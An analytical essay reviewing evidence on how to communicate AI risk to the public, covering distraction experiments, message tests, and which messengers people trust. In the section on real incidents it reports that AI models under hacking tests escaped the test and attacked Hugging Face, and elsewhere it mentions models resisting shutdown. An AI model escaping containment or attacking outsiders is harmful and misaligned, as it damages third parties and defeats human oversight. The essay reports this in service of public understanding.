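Even if all four effects were real, efforts to reduce present harms might not suffer. New investment could pay for work on both present and future risks, and fear of future systems could strengthen the case for regulating current ones. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may help against discrimination but do little to stop an AI from escaping human control.

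Their examples show that companies and politicians can deal with present harms while others warn of extinction, but not how much more they would have done without the warnings. The reconstruction also asks critics to prove more than they need to, since any one of the four effects could cause distraction without the other three. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and so has an interest in the answer.

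Swoboda and colleagues also draw on an analysis from late 2023 that looked for signs of distraction in policy, internet searches and funding. Searches for AI ethics organisations and their leading figures had mostly held steady or increased after that spring's warnings. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $1.33 million over three years, its largest grant to the group up to then. But searches about copyright seemed to fall slightly when interest in existential risk rose, and three of the four discussions of risk at the Bletchley summit concerned topics related to existential risk. The analysis also covered only a few months, and many grants take longer than that to arrange.

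The article on the UN's digital compact argues that people in wealthy countries call extinction the most important risk while overlooking people in the global South whom AI could harm much sooner, for instance through disinformation. It gives Kenya as an example of a country that already had misinformation wars before large language models arrived. This objection is about whose suffering should come first, so it would remain even if extinction messages distracted nobody, and counting searches or grants cannot settle it.

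### Three experiments on distraction

The distraction hypothesis is easier to test on individuals, since researchers can show some people warnings of extinction and see whether they then care less about bias or job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

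In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, a second read about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risks differed from those of the control group. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

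| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harms (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most ratings of present harms also rose slightly. People in every group, including those who had just read about catastrophe, thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

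The fall of 0.42 points in May is consistent with the distraction hypothesis and narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and participants rated every present harm on the list instead of one picked at random. The P value reported for June implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with a slight fall but not with one as large as May's. However, half of the participants in May were British and none were in June, so the June experiment cannot show whether British readers react differently.

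The question about impact may also have been a poor measure. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, which is odd because existential risks include human extinction. Some may have taken "significant" to mean relevant to their own lives. The three ratings also measure what people think AI will do, not how much it worries them.

A larger limitation is that people can rate both kinds of harm highly without having to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi's first two experiments included ranking tasks, which do force a choice, but their conclusion about distraction is based on the ratings. Institutions have to choose. An editor can't give the front page to both extinction and biased hiring software, a legislative committee has only so many days for hearings, and a foundation may have a fixed budget. Any shift in these institutions' priorities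 could take months to appear and would not show up in a survey that people complete minutes after reading five headlines.

Readers of the study disagree about how much it settles. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more cautiously counts the study as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Hoes herself, quoted in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come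 at the expense of alertness to present problems, and the experiments support this cautious claim.

### More concern, but how much salience?

Americans are more likely to think of AI as an extinction risk than they were in 2022. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tracks the share who name AI when asked to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. That share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The question doesn't mention AI, which makes it better than one that does. But the latest survey had only 300 participants, so the figure could be off by about five points either way, and the Observatory does not consider the 34% very meaningful on its own. "Aware" is also misleading, because someone who knows the arguments well but rejects them counts as unaware.

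The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and heavy news coverage of AI systems misbehaving in the summer of 2026 caused the latest rise. If so, events may have had more effect than any campaign's choice of words. The rise also doesn't measure how much AI matters to voters, because respondents rank AI against asteroids and nuclear war, not against voters' other concerns, such as rent and health care.

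Prompted questions produce much higher figures. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, about twice the 35% who counted AI among the important issues for their vote in AP-NORC's October poll. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried, though, about people using AI to harm others.

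Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Extinction messages reached people of all political views in those years, so exposure alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

People can also believe that AI might end humanity without worrying much about it. In June 2023, 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement, but Rethink Priorities estimated that 68% worried about AI's negative effects "only a little bit" or less in their daily lives. Wilson points to a similar gap in an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, in which 22% of people thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, but fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI.

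Wilson thinks people have not grasped what their own beliefs imply, and that better explanations would fix this. That may be true of some people. Others may have given a number because a survey asked for one, or may see no point in worrying about something they cannot influence. More explanation would do little for people who feel powerless, who might respond better to a specific request, such as to support a bill.

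People concerned about AI may also want different policies from the campaigners. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

There is even less evidence on whether these messages lead people to act. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in their first experiment to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on beliefs about risk. Wilson asked about support for regulation, and Kestin and Soares asked whether extinction risk should be a global priority, but agreeing with either takes no effort. Trippenbach and colleagues looked for messages that mobilise people, and their respondents judged extinction less compelling than other themes. None of these studies contacted people again weeks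 later to ask whether AI had become more important to how they would vote, or whether they had called a representative.

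## Messages about jobs, children and the environment

Two studies have compared messages about extinction with other messages about AI risk by asking which would move people to act. Extinction came last in both, but the top message differed. Americans in October 2025 favoured messages about jobs, followed by messages about children. In Britain in March 2026, messages about environmental harms did best, with jobs well behind.

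### The American test

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. The 1,063 respondents in their MaxDiff test compared three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents tended to reject the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk had the lowest average.

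One mental-health message was a one-line story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It did badly, perhaps because it opens with a benefit and leaves the reader to work out what went wrong. On jobs and children, messages that stated a risk plainly did better than those that appealed to consensus, what other people were doing, or a vivid story. The three messages about children got similar scores, so the choice of wording may matter less in a campaign that leads with children.

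People aged 65 and over with adult children favored both leading themes the most. Messages about children did especially well with women, and people without children ranked the theme second. Respondents aged 25 to 34 reacted most strongly to inequality, while those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues consider children's safety a concern of both parties.

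They call existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics" in their summary, but this overstates their results. It came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. If the sample was spread evenly over six age bands, each had fewer than 180 people, so the ranking among the youngest could be due to chance. Still, a campaign aimed at students has less reason than others to avoid the subject.

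The Seismic Foundation's five-country survey from June 2025 helps explain why messages about jobs and children did well. It found that 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on human relationships. In focus groups, people talked about respect and being replaceable as well as finding work. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI less as a problem in itself than as one of several forces making life more pressured and less secure.

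The focus groups also showed a weakness in messages about jobs. Participants cared about jobs but rarely connected their own worries with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. When they discussed children, they repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers whose suicides the press linked to chatbots. A parent who hears about those deaths, by contrast, can blame a company and ask for its product to be regulated.

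### The audiences Seismic picked out

*On the Razor's Edge*, Seismic Foundation's report on the June survey, identifies five groups that the foundation considers ready for civic action. In the survey, people who wanted more AI regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one.

To find the groups, Seismic asked each respondent to choose a position between two opposing statements on each of 15 scales. Many answers went together, so the analysts used principal component analysis, which combines correlated answers into a smaller number of uncorrelated indices. The first three indices captured 49% of the variation. The analysts then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the population as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. It calculates the probability that a person with answers x belongs to cluster k:

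P(k | x) = πₖNₖ(x) / Σⱼ πⱼNⱼ(x)

Here πₖ is the cluster's share of the population and Nₖ(x) measures how common those answers are within it. For example, if the smaller of two clusters holds 20% of the population and a person's answers are eight times as common there as in the larger one, the probability that the person belongs to the smaller cluster is (0.2 × 8) / (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1), or 67%.

Seismic used 20 clusters, choosing the number with a formula that balances closeness of fit against complexity. It assigned each respondent to their most probable cluster, so the person in the example would count as a full member of the smaller cluster despite a one-in-three chance of belonging elsewhere. The groups are therefore less distinct than their names suggest.

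Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of them to campaigners. They estimate that the five countries have about 20 million "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who tend to be highly educated, hold mid-level white-collar jobs and protest much more often than average. These people are keen users of AI but fear for their jobs, and they are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything they do.

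The roughly 31 million "World Guardians" are slightly older, more affluent and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and worry about climate change. They think their own jobs are fairly safe, but they are almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. Sixty percent of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

The paper's claim that these are the easiest people to mobilise is unproven. Seismic singled them out partly because they already took civic action and worried about AI, but that doesn't mean a message about AI would get them to do more. The message scores are broken down by traits such as age and vote, but not by these groups. A message about jobs seems to suit the Tech-Positive Urbanites. World Guardians, who worry more about the wider world than about their own work, might respond better to one about the climate.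 Even a message about existential risk might appeal to them, since 57% worry about AI making decisions in warfare.

### The British trial

In a preregistered, randomized trial with 3,467 participants, Social Change Lab had people read about one of AI's harms and then measured their willingness to act, instead of asking them to compare messages. The 11 arguments covered harms such as job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction caused by superintelligent AI. *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, 2026) describes the results. Rogers is a senior researcher at the lab.

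According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index of willingness to act, jobs 58, harms to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people, and they can't come from the common formula that sets the lowest result to 0, because extinction came last with a score of 14.

The lab may have measured each argument's effect against a baseline and divided it by the largest effect. Then, if reading about environmental harms raised petition signing by 7 percentage points, reading about extinction would have raised it by about 1. Or the lab may have converted several outcomes to a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged them. Extinction could then score 14 by coming last on most outcomes but not all, even if the differences were small.

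The lab's funding proposal on Manifund planned only eight conditions, but the trial tested 11 arguments. If the lab split participants evenly, each argument had about 315 readers, or slightly fewer if there was a control group. Over a quarter of all participants signed the petition for AI regulation. At that rate, two groups of 300 would have to differ by about 7 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The trial could probably distinguish the highest-ranked arguments from the lowest, but differences between neighbouring ranks may be due to chance.

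Rogers and colleagues report that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. The forum post makes the stronger claim that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. It also says people were more willing to act when they thought a harm was happening now and when they were concerned for others, especially those they felt responsible for.

The lab randomly assigned the arguments people read, but not how angry they felt. People who already distrusted technology companies may have been both angrier and more willing to sign, whatever they read. If so, a campaign that made its readers angrier would not necessarily win more signatures.

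Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-generated letter from an unnamed person in the future, or a similar letter written as if by their own future child. Both letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to an environmental charity. Concern for others may be correlated with action but not enough to cause it.

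Rogers and colleagues note that the Climate Emergency Fund, one of the lab's donors, has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. The fund therefore has a direct stake in the result. The result concerns only persuasion, and would hold even if people's beliefs about AI's use of water and energy were wrong.

### Why the studies disagree about jobs

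| | American test | British trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | October 2025 | March 2026 |
| Participants | 1,063 | 3,467 |
| Task | Pick the most and least compelling messages | Read about a harm, report willingness to act, choose whether to sign a petition |
| First place | Jobs | Environmental harms |
| Last place | Existential risk | Extinction |
| Notable omission | The environment | Children's use of AI companions |

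The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because jobs ranked well above extinction in both. The American study, by Trippenbach and colleagues, did not test a message about the environment. If it had, and that message had ranked first, jobs would have come second and the two rankings would be much more alike.

Messages about children did well in the American test, but the nearest British theme, harms to relationships, scored only 38. Campaigners who treat "children and relationships" as one subject, as Trippenbach and colleagues do in their recommendations, may be combining a strong theme with a weak one. According to the forum post, anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers in the week when the scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people used to make fake nude images, peaked. A trial that tested children as a separate theme might have had a different winner.

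The studies also measured different things. Americans predicted which messages would move them, and such predictions can be wrong. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a field trial with 350,000 Facebook users. People had said that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them, but urgent instructions with pictures of climate damage worked better. Clicking on an advertisement is a small act, but the trial recorded what people actually did. The American respondents may likewise have chosen jobs because the subject worried them, even if a message about jobs would not have led them to contact a representative.

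*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) also found that worry about jobs does not simply turn into political action. The preregistered survey experiment covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and recorded signatures on real Change.org petitions. Pessimism about the effect of AI and automation on the labour market was widespread, but the paper's subtitle summarizes the result as "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential". A campaign that turns job losses into a partisan argument could therefore win fewer signatures than one that does not.

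National differences may matter too. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and living costs made jobs a more pressing subject for Americans, and note that workers in Europe generally have stronger legal protection. Britons are also worried about jobs, so if the subject mobilises them poorly, there must be another reason. In the King's College London survey, six in ten thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates, and half expected its impact to be worse than a normal recession, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*.

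The missing themes and the different tasks could explain the whole disagreement, even if Britons and Americans respond alike. Social Change Lab proposed studies in both countries, and running the same trial in each would show whether nationality matters.

Other evidence suggests that messages about the environment would be effective in the United States. In an online experiment by Brodeur and colleagues at the end of 2025, negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies for AI adoption. That experiment measured attitudes, but Americans are also taking action. Community opposition stalled or defeated data-centre projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, according to research cited by Waging Nonviolence (2026). In Seattle, residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails, and the council then adopted a moratorium.

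Writers who want campaigns to drop extinction often compare these numbers with the turnout at AI safety protests. The forum post contrasts 300 people at a march about extinction with hundreds of thousands organising against local data centres. This comparison is weak evidence about wording, because opponents of a data centre have neighbours with the same problem, a council meeting to attend and a permit that officials can refuse, while people who fear extinction have no such meeting. They might turn out for a hearing on a specific AI bill, but the local campaigns don't show whether the invitation should open with extinction or jobs.

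### Three proposed barriers to extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness of extinction messages to three psychological barriers: people avoid thinking about death, have a poor intuition for exponential growth, and cannot relate an AI takeover to their own lives. They took these ideas from research on other subjects and acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies to AI. Their own test recorded which messages people rejected but did not record their reasons.

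The argument about death relies on terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of their own death defend their self-esteem and their existing worldview. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might therefore catch people's attention but then make them dismiss the message.

This is a weak foundation, because the theory has a poor record in replications. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues had 21 laboratories repeat a classic experiment in which Americans think about their own death and then judge the writers of essays for and against their country. The reminder of death had no clear effect on those judgments. Supporters of the theory dispute the analysis.

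Even if the theory is right, it fits the AI results poorly. In the American test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, although such weapons also threaten the reader's life. Focus groups kept returning to stories about dead teenagers. And when Hoes and Gilardi showed people headlines about existential risk, they rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm, which we would not expect if they were pushing the idea away. At most, avoiding the thought of death might explain why people accept the warning and then do nothing.

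The evidence that people underestimate exponential growth is much older and less contested. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every six months. After five years, it has doubled ten times and is 1,024 times as high. Someone who saw the first doubling and expected the same amount to be added every six months would predict a value only 11 times as high. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that even highly educated people make this mistake, including people who know about it. They think the mistake makes scenarios of runaway AI progress feel unrealistic.

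Misjudging exponential growth could make people think that dangerous AI is further away than it is. But it should also make them underestimate how soon AI could take their jobs, and messages about jobs still did well. Campaigners can avoid the problem by describing what AI systems did last year and what they do now, which people can compare without understanding exponential growth.

The claim about personal reference has more support from the message tests. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, and few can do that with a superintelligence that builds incomprehensible megaprojects. Films such as *The Terminator* supply images, but they may make the danger look like fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced opinion, but they think it succeeded because its audience had seen pictures of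 Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War.

People who remember a message may not act on it, however, and a message can be personally relevant without appealing to self-interest. Grandparents with nothing to fear from a chatbot may still respond to a message about children. The British trial linked action with concern for others, which is hard to explain if people act only on threats to themselves.

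A message may also seem impersonal because of how it is told rather than because of its subject. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in which stories about AI risks raised more concern when they had identifiable victims than when they gave statistics. The experiment measured concern rather than action, but it suggests that campaigners should try an extinction message about particular people before concluding that the theme cannot work.

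The forum post proposes another explanation, that the prospect of extinction makes people feel powerless because it leaves nobody to rescue. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving two groups the same warning, telling only one group about a specific bill and a legislator to call, and counting the calls from each.

### Do campaigns on present harms lead to wider safeguards?

Someone who worries mainly about catastrophe has little reason to campaign on jobs or chatbots unless the resulting rules also reduce catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think such rules can, because familiar harms draw attention to AI and put pressure on politicians to act, and some of the rules they then write, such as safety testing before release, apply to many kinds of danger. They compare this with environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security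 eventually became a single political cause.

Their evidence for the beginning of this process is mixed. Online searches for "AI suicide" rose after press reports of deaths in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, but searches for "AI regulation" rose only after the last of these.

The UK's Online Safety Act is a better precedent for rules that expand well beyond the complaint that prompted them. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. According to the forum post, such cases helped produce the Act, which covers content moderation, age checks and oversight by a regulator. But the Act still deals with what people encounter online, and does not require an AI company to show that it can control its most capable model.

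Whether a rule helps prevent catastrophe depends on what it covers as well as its name. A test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm will not show whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen or would resist being shut down.

| Rule | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals products that harm users | Reveals near misses, if companies must report internal failures |
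| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff expose a product that harms children | Lets staff expose a dangerous model that outsiders don't know about |
| Independent audits | Check for bias and child safety | Check security and control, if the law tells auditors to |
| Testing before release | Finds harmful advice | Finds dangerous abilities, but too late if the model can do damage inside the company |
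| Liability | Compensates victims and makes companies more careful | Deters smaller disasters, but nobody can sue after extinction |
| Age limits on chatbots | Protect children | Little or none |
| Retraining and income support | Help displaced workers | Little or none |
| Limits on data centres | Protect local water and power supplies | May slow the growth of computing power or move it elsewhere |

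The rules that campaigns on present harms can win most easily often overlap least with those needed to oversee AI. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves warn that politicians might stop at age restrictions or parental controls, which could satisfy the public without helping governments oversee AI. Similarly, after residents and Extinction Rebellion activists fought Meta's plan for a data centre in the Dutch town of Zeewolde, the company withdrew, and the Netherlands restricted data centres above 70 megawatts to two sites. That restriction doesn't limit what companies may train in them.

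In the same 2025 session, California's legislature regulated AI chatbots and adopted SB 53, the first US law aimed directly at the developers of the most advanced models. SB 53 requires these companies to disclose how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It also bars them from punishing staff who speak up. New York signed its own law in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026, adding annual audits by independent third parties. According to the forum post, none of the three states requires an independent evaluation before a company releases a model.

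California legislators passed a bill on catastrophic risks in 2024 that was stronger than SB 53, but the governor vetoed it. Work on such laws therefore began before Adam Raine's death made headlines, so the session that produced SB 53 is not proof that concern about chatbots led to the law. Public anger about chatbots may have made SB 53 easier to sign, but the timing alone cannot show that it did. California also acted while the public still ranked AI low among its priorities, which counts against the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that mobilising people around everyday harms is "necessary".

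The clearest link between the two causes may be the defence of existing laws. Technology companies want Congress to override state AI laws, and by mid-2026 draft federal legislation would have frozen state rules on model development for three years. In ARI's *Coalition petition urges Democratic AI commission to oppose preemption*, campaigners call on Democratic leaders to resist such plans, citing safeguards for children, protections for workers and limits on data centres. Parents who sign because they worry about chatbots also help to protect SB 53, which they may not know about.

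That alliance has limits. One commenter on the forum post thinks the risk of extinction is "massively overblown" and would refuse to join a movement devoted to it, but would join one about harms that are already visible. Someone with this view could support incident reporting or audits. If the campaign then asked such supporters to back a halt to advanced AI, it would need to persuade them of a danger they didn't believe in when they joined.

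## What makes a warning of catastrophe believable

People can join a campaign over chatbots or data centres without accepting that AI could cause a catastrophe. Whether they come to believe it may depend on what has already gone wrong, who is warning them and how the argument is put together. The most direct evidence comes from a few focus groups in the summer of 2026.

### Real incidents

In its first round of dial tests, on 28 and 29 July, Engagious tried to persuade groups of conservatives and liberals that catastrophe was a serious possibility by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

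For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a real incident. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Booth reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). Many participants were horrified. According to Engagious, people in this round saw future risks as plausible, whereas those in the first had seen fearmongering.

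OpenAI had disclosed the incident on 21 July, a week before the first round, but most participants had not heard of it when they arrived in August. News coverage was evidently not enough, and they needed someone to explain the incident in terms they could follow. The Existential Risk Observatory's guess that reports of misbehaving AI raised awareness that summer could still be right, because a rise of ten percentage points leaves many people who missed the news.

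These were focus groups, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. The revised script also removed three billionaires when it added the incident, and that removal alone might have pleased conservatives. A survey experiment could separate these effects with four versions of the script: with the executives, with the incident, with both and with neither.

Still, an incident might persuade people where an executive fails, because they can check whether an attack happened but have to trust the executive's judgment about the future. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told the police about this attack before it knew whose models were responsible, and that OpenAI later called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". The two companies agreed on the basic facts despite having different interests.

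The incident shows that models can escape a test and attack outsiders, but that is only part of the case for catastrophe. The immediate damage was limited, and someone could accept every detail and still doubt that an AI could defeat all human efforts to stop it.

### How vivid cases distort judgments of frequency

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked people whether letters such as K appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most chose the first because it is easier to think of words that start with a given letter, but K is more common as the third letter.

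A dramatic story about AI can mislead people about how common an event is. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests and a model escapes from one of them, a rate of 0.01%. If the company had run only 100 tests, the rate would be 1%, but the news story could be identical. Listeners remember the escape and never learn how many tests ended without one.

One case can still justify a large change of mind. A single escape disproves the belief that no model can escape from a test, but it doesn't show that escapes are common. Campaigners who use the Hugging Face story can guard against that conclusion by saying how often such incidents are known to happen, or that nobody knows.

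The habit can also make people too calm. Nobody can remember a human extinction, so the idea may feel less likely than the evidence warrants. Researchers have found that stories with identifiable victims raise concern about AI more than statistics do, but this finding doesn't show whether the stories leave people with an accurate view of the risk.

### Scientists, executives and politicians

Americans trust scientists more than company chiefs to make decisions about AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll from May in which 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some", compared with 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the heads of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all. AI companies helped sponsor the gala where the network presented these findings, but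 their sponsorship gave the network no reason to make executives look bad.

People who use AI several times a day are more likely than adults in general to trust executives on AI regulation. Asked whose judgment they would trust more, 44% of these users chose a company chief and 34% chose Congress. Among all adults, 26% chose the company chief, 34% chose their member of Congress and 40% were unsure. An executive's warning might therefore work quite well on an audience of programmers.

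Trusting people to make decisions is different from believing their warnings. Someone may not want Altman to write the rules and still believe him when he says that AI is dangerous. Rainey Center's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that, by 54% to 15%, voters say technology chiefs should stay out of politics.

Executives who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe invite the question of why they are racing to build it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that critics suspect hypocrisy or fear-based marketing when such warnings come from companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. The critics have some grounds for this, because talk of danger, though it frightens customers, also supports the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely, which helps with fundraising, as Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out.

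Most Americans do not dismiss AI leaders' warnings of existential risk as a marketing stunt. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September poll by Politico in which 26% did, while about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore concludes that the public largely believes the industry's leaders. But people may fear AI for reasons unrelated to those warnings, and those who did not call the warnings a stunt may have been unsure.

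Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, shows how campaigners can use AI executives' warnings without vouching for the executives. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In a statement titled *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*, the group's director, Evan Greer, said that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but urged people to believe them about the danger. Greer wanted lawmakers to take policy from independent experts, civil society and the communities most affected.

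Companies can have different motives for different claims. A company normally has reason to hide the dangers of its product, so an admission of danger deserves some weight. It also has reason to favour rules that keep competitors out, so its policy proposals deserve suspicion. The admission deserves less weight if talk of danger attracts investors, because the company then loses little by making it. A warning is more believable when the speaker gives something up to make it. Landymore mentions a researcher who quit Anthropic that month and accused it of "gambling with our lives". That person gave up a job to speak, and might convince some of the people who dismissed Altman and Amodei.

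Even if people believe an executive's warning, it may not help a campaign for regulation. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to support regulation, while people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to. This is only a correlation, but some people who hear a sincere-sounding executive describe a danger may conclude that the company has it under control.

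Politicians start with little trust, since Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI, as Fortune reported. They also risk making the subject partisan. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026) found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. But in September 2026, 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*.

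The parties have also reversed positions on whether AI can be trusted. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Axios (2026) suggested in May that President Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured some Republicans. If so, Republicans could now be less likely to believe a warning if it comes from a prominent Democrat. Majorities in both parties still want strict regulation, so a joint appeal by a Democrat and a Republican would be worth testing.

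### Experiments that change only the messenger

Researchers have to give people identical words under different names to learn whether a warning would be more convincing from someone else, because polls about trust cannot show this. Very few have done so for AI, and no published experiment appears to compare a scientist, a company chief, a politician and an online creator delivering the same warning of catastrophe.

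The closest study is about AI's energy use. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave Americans a positive or a negative text attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing, and the analysis covered 2,142 people. The negative text lowered belief in AI's environmental benefits by 28 points on a 200-point scale when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a journalist. The positive text raised that belief by 20 to 21 points with either source.

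Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, but the messenger made a significant difference to only one, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI. With so many comparisons, that result could easily be chance. They also cite an earlier experiment on home heating, in which the content of the message mattered but the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness did not.

Despite these results, Engagious may still have been right to drop the executives. The journalist in the energy experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority, and neither speaker was selling AI. People may ignore the difference between two fairly neutral sources and still discount a warning from someone with billions of dollars at stake.

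Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, did the reverse and showed voters real quotations without the speakers' names. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that people who build AI should cultivate moral discernment, while 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's that developing AI is a moral obligation. The Pope's statement is hard to oppose, so the result is little evidence of whether a pope makes a good messenger. Showing a second group the same quotations with names attached would have measured how much each speaker's name raised or lowered agreement.

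Campaigners might instead cite scientists as a group. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific agreement made people think that more scientists agreed. This led to more favourable beliefs and more hope, which increased support for AI research. But the paper is about AI's benefits, and experts do not agree that AI threatens human survival. A truthful message about consensus would need a narrower claim that most experts accept.

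### Online creators

AI safety groups have started paying people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, California, in 2026 for about a dozen experienced creators. The fellows included former climate activists and someone who had made videos about books. During the programme, 60% of their output had to be about AI's effects on society, a topic that covered automation at work as well as catastrophe.

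Paid collaborations and sponsorships can greatly increase a campaign's reach. ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views across all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science series SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. These figures count how many times people started watching, but they don't measure how many believed what they heard.

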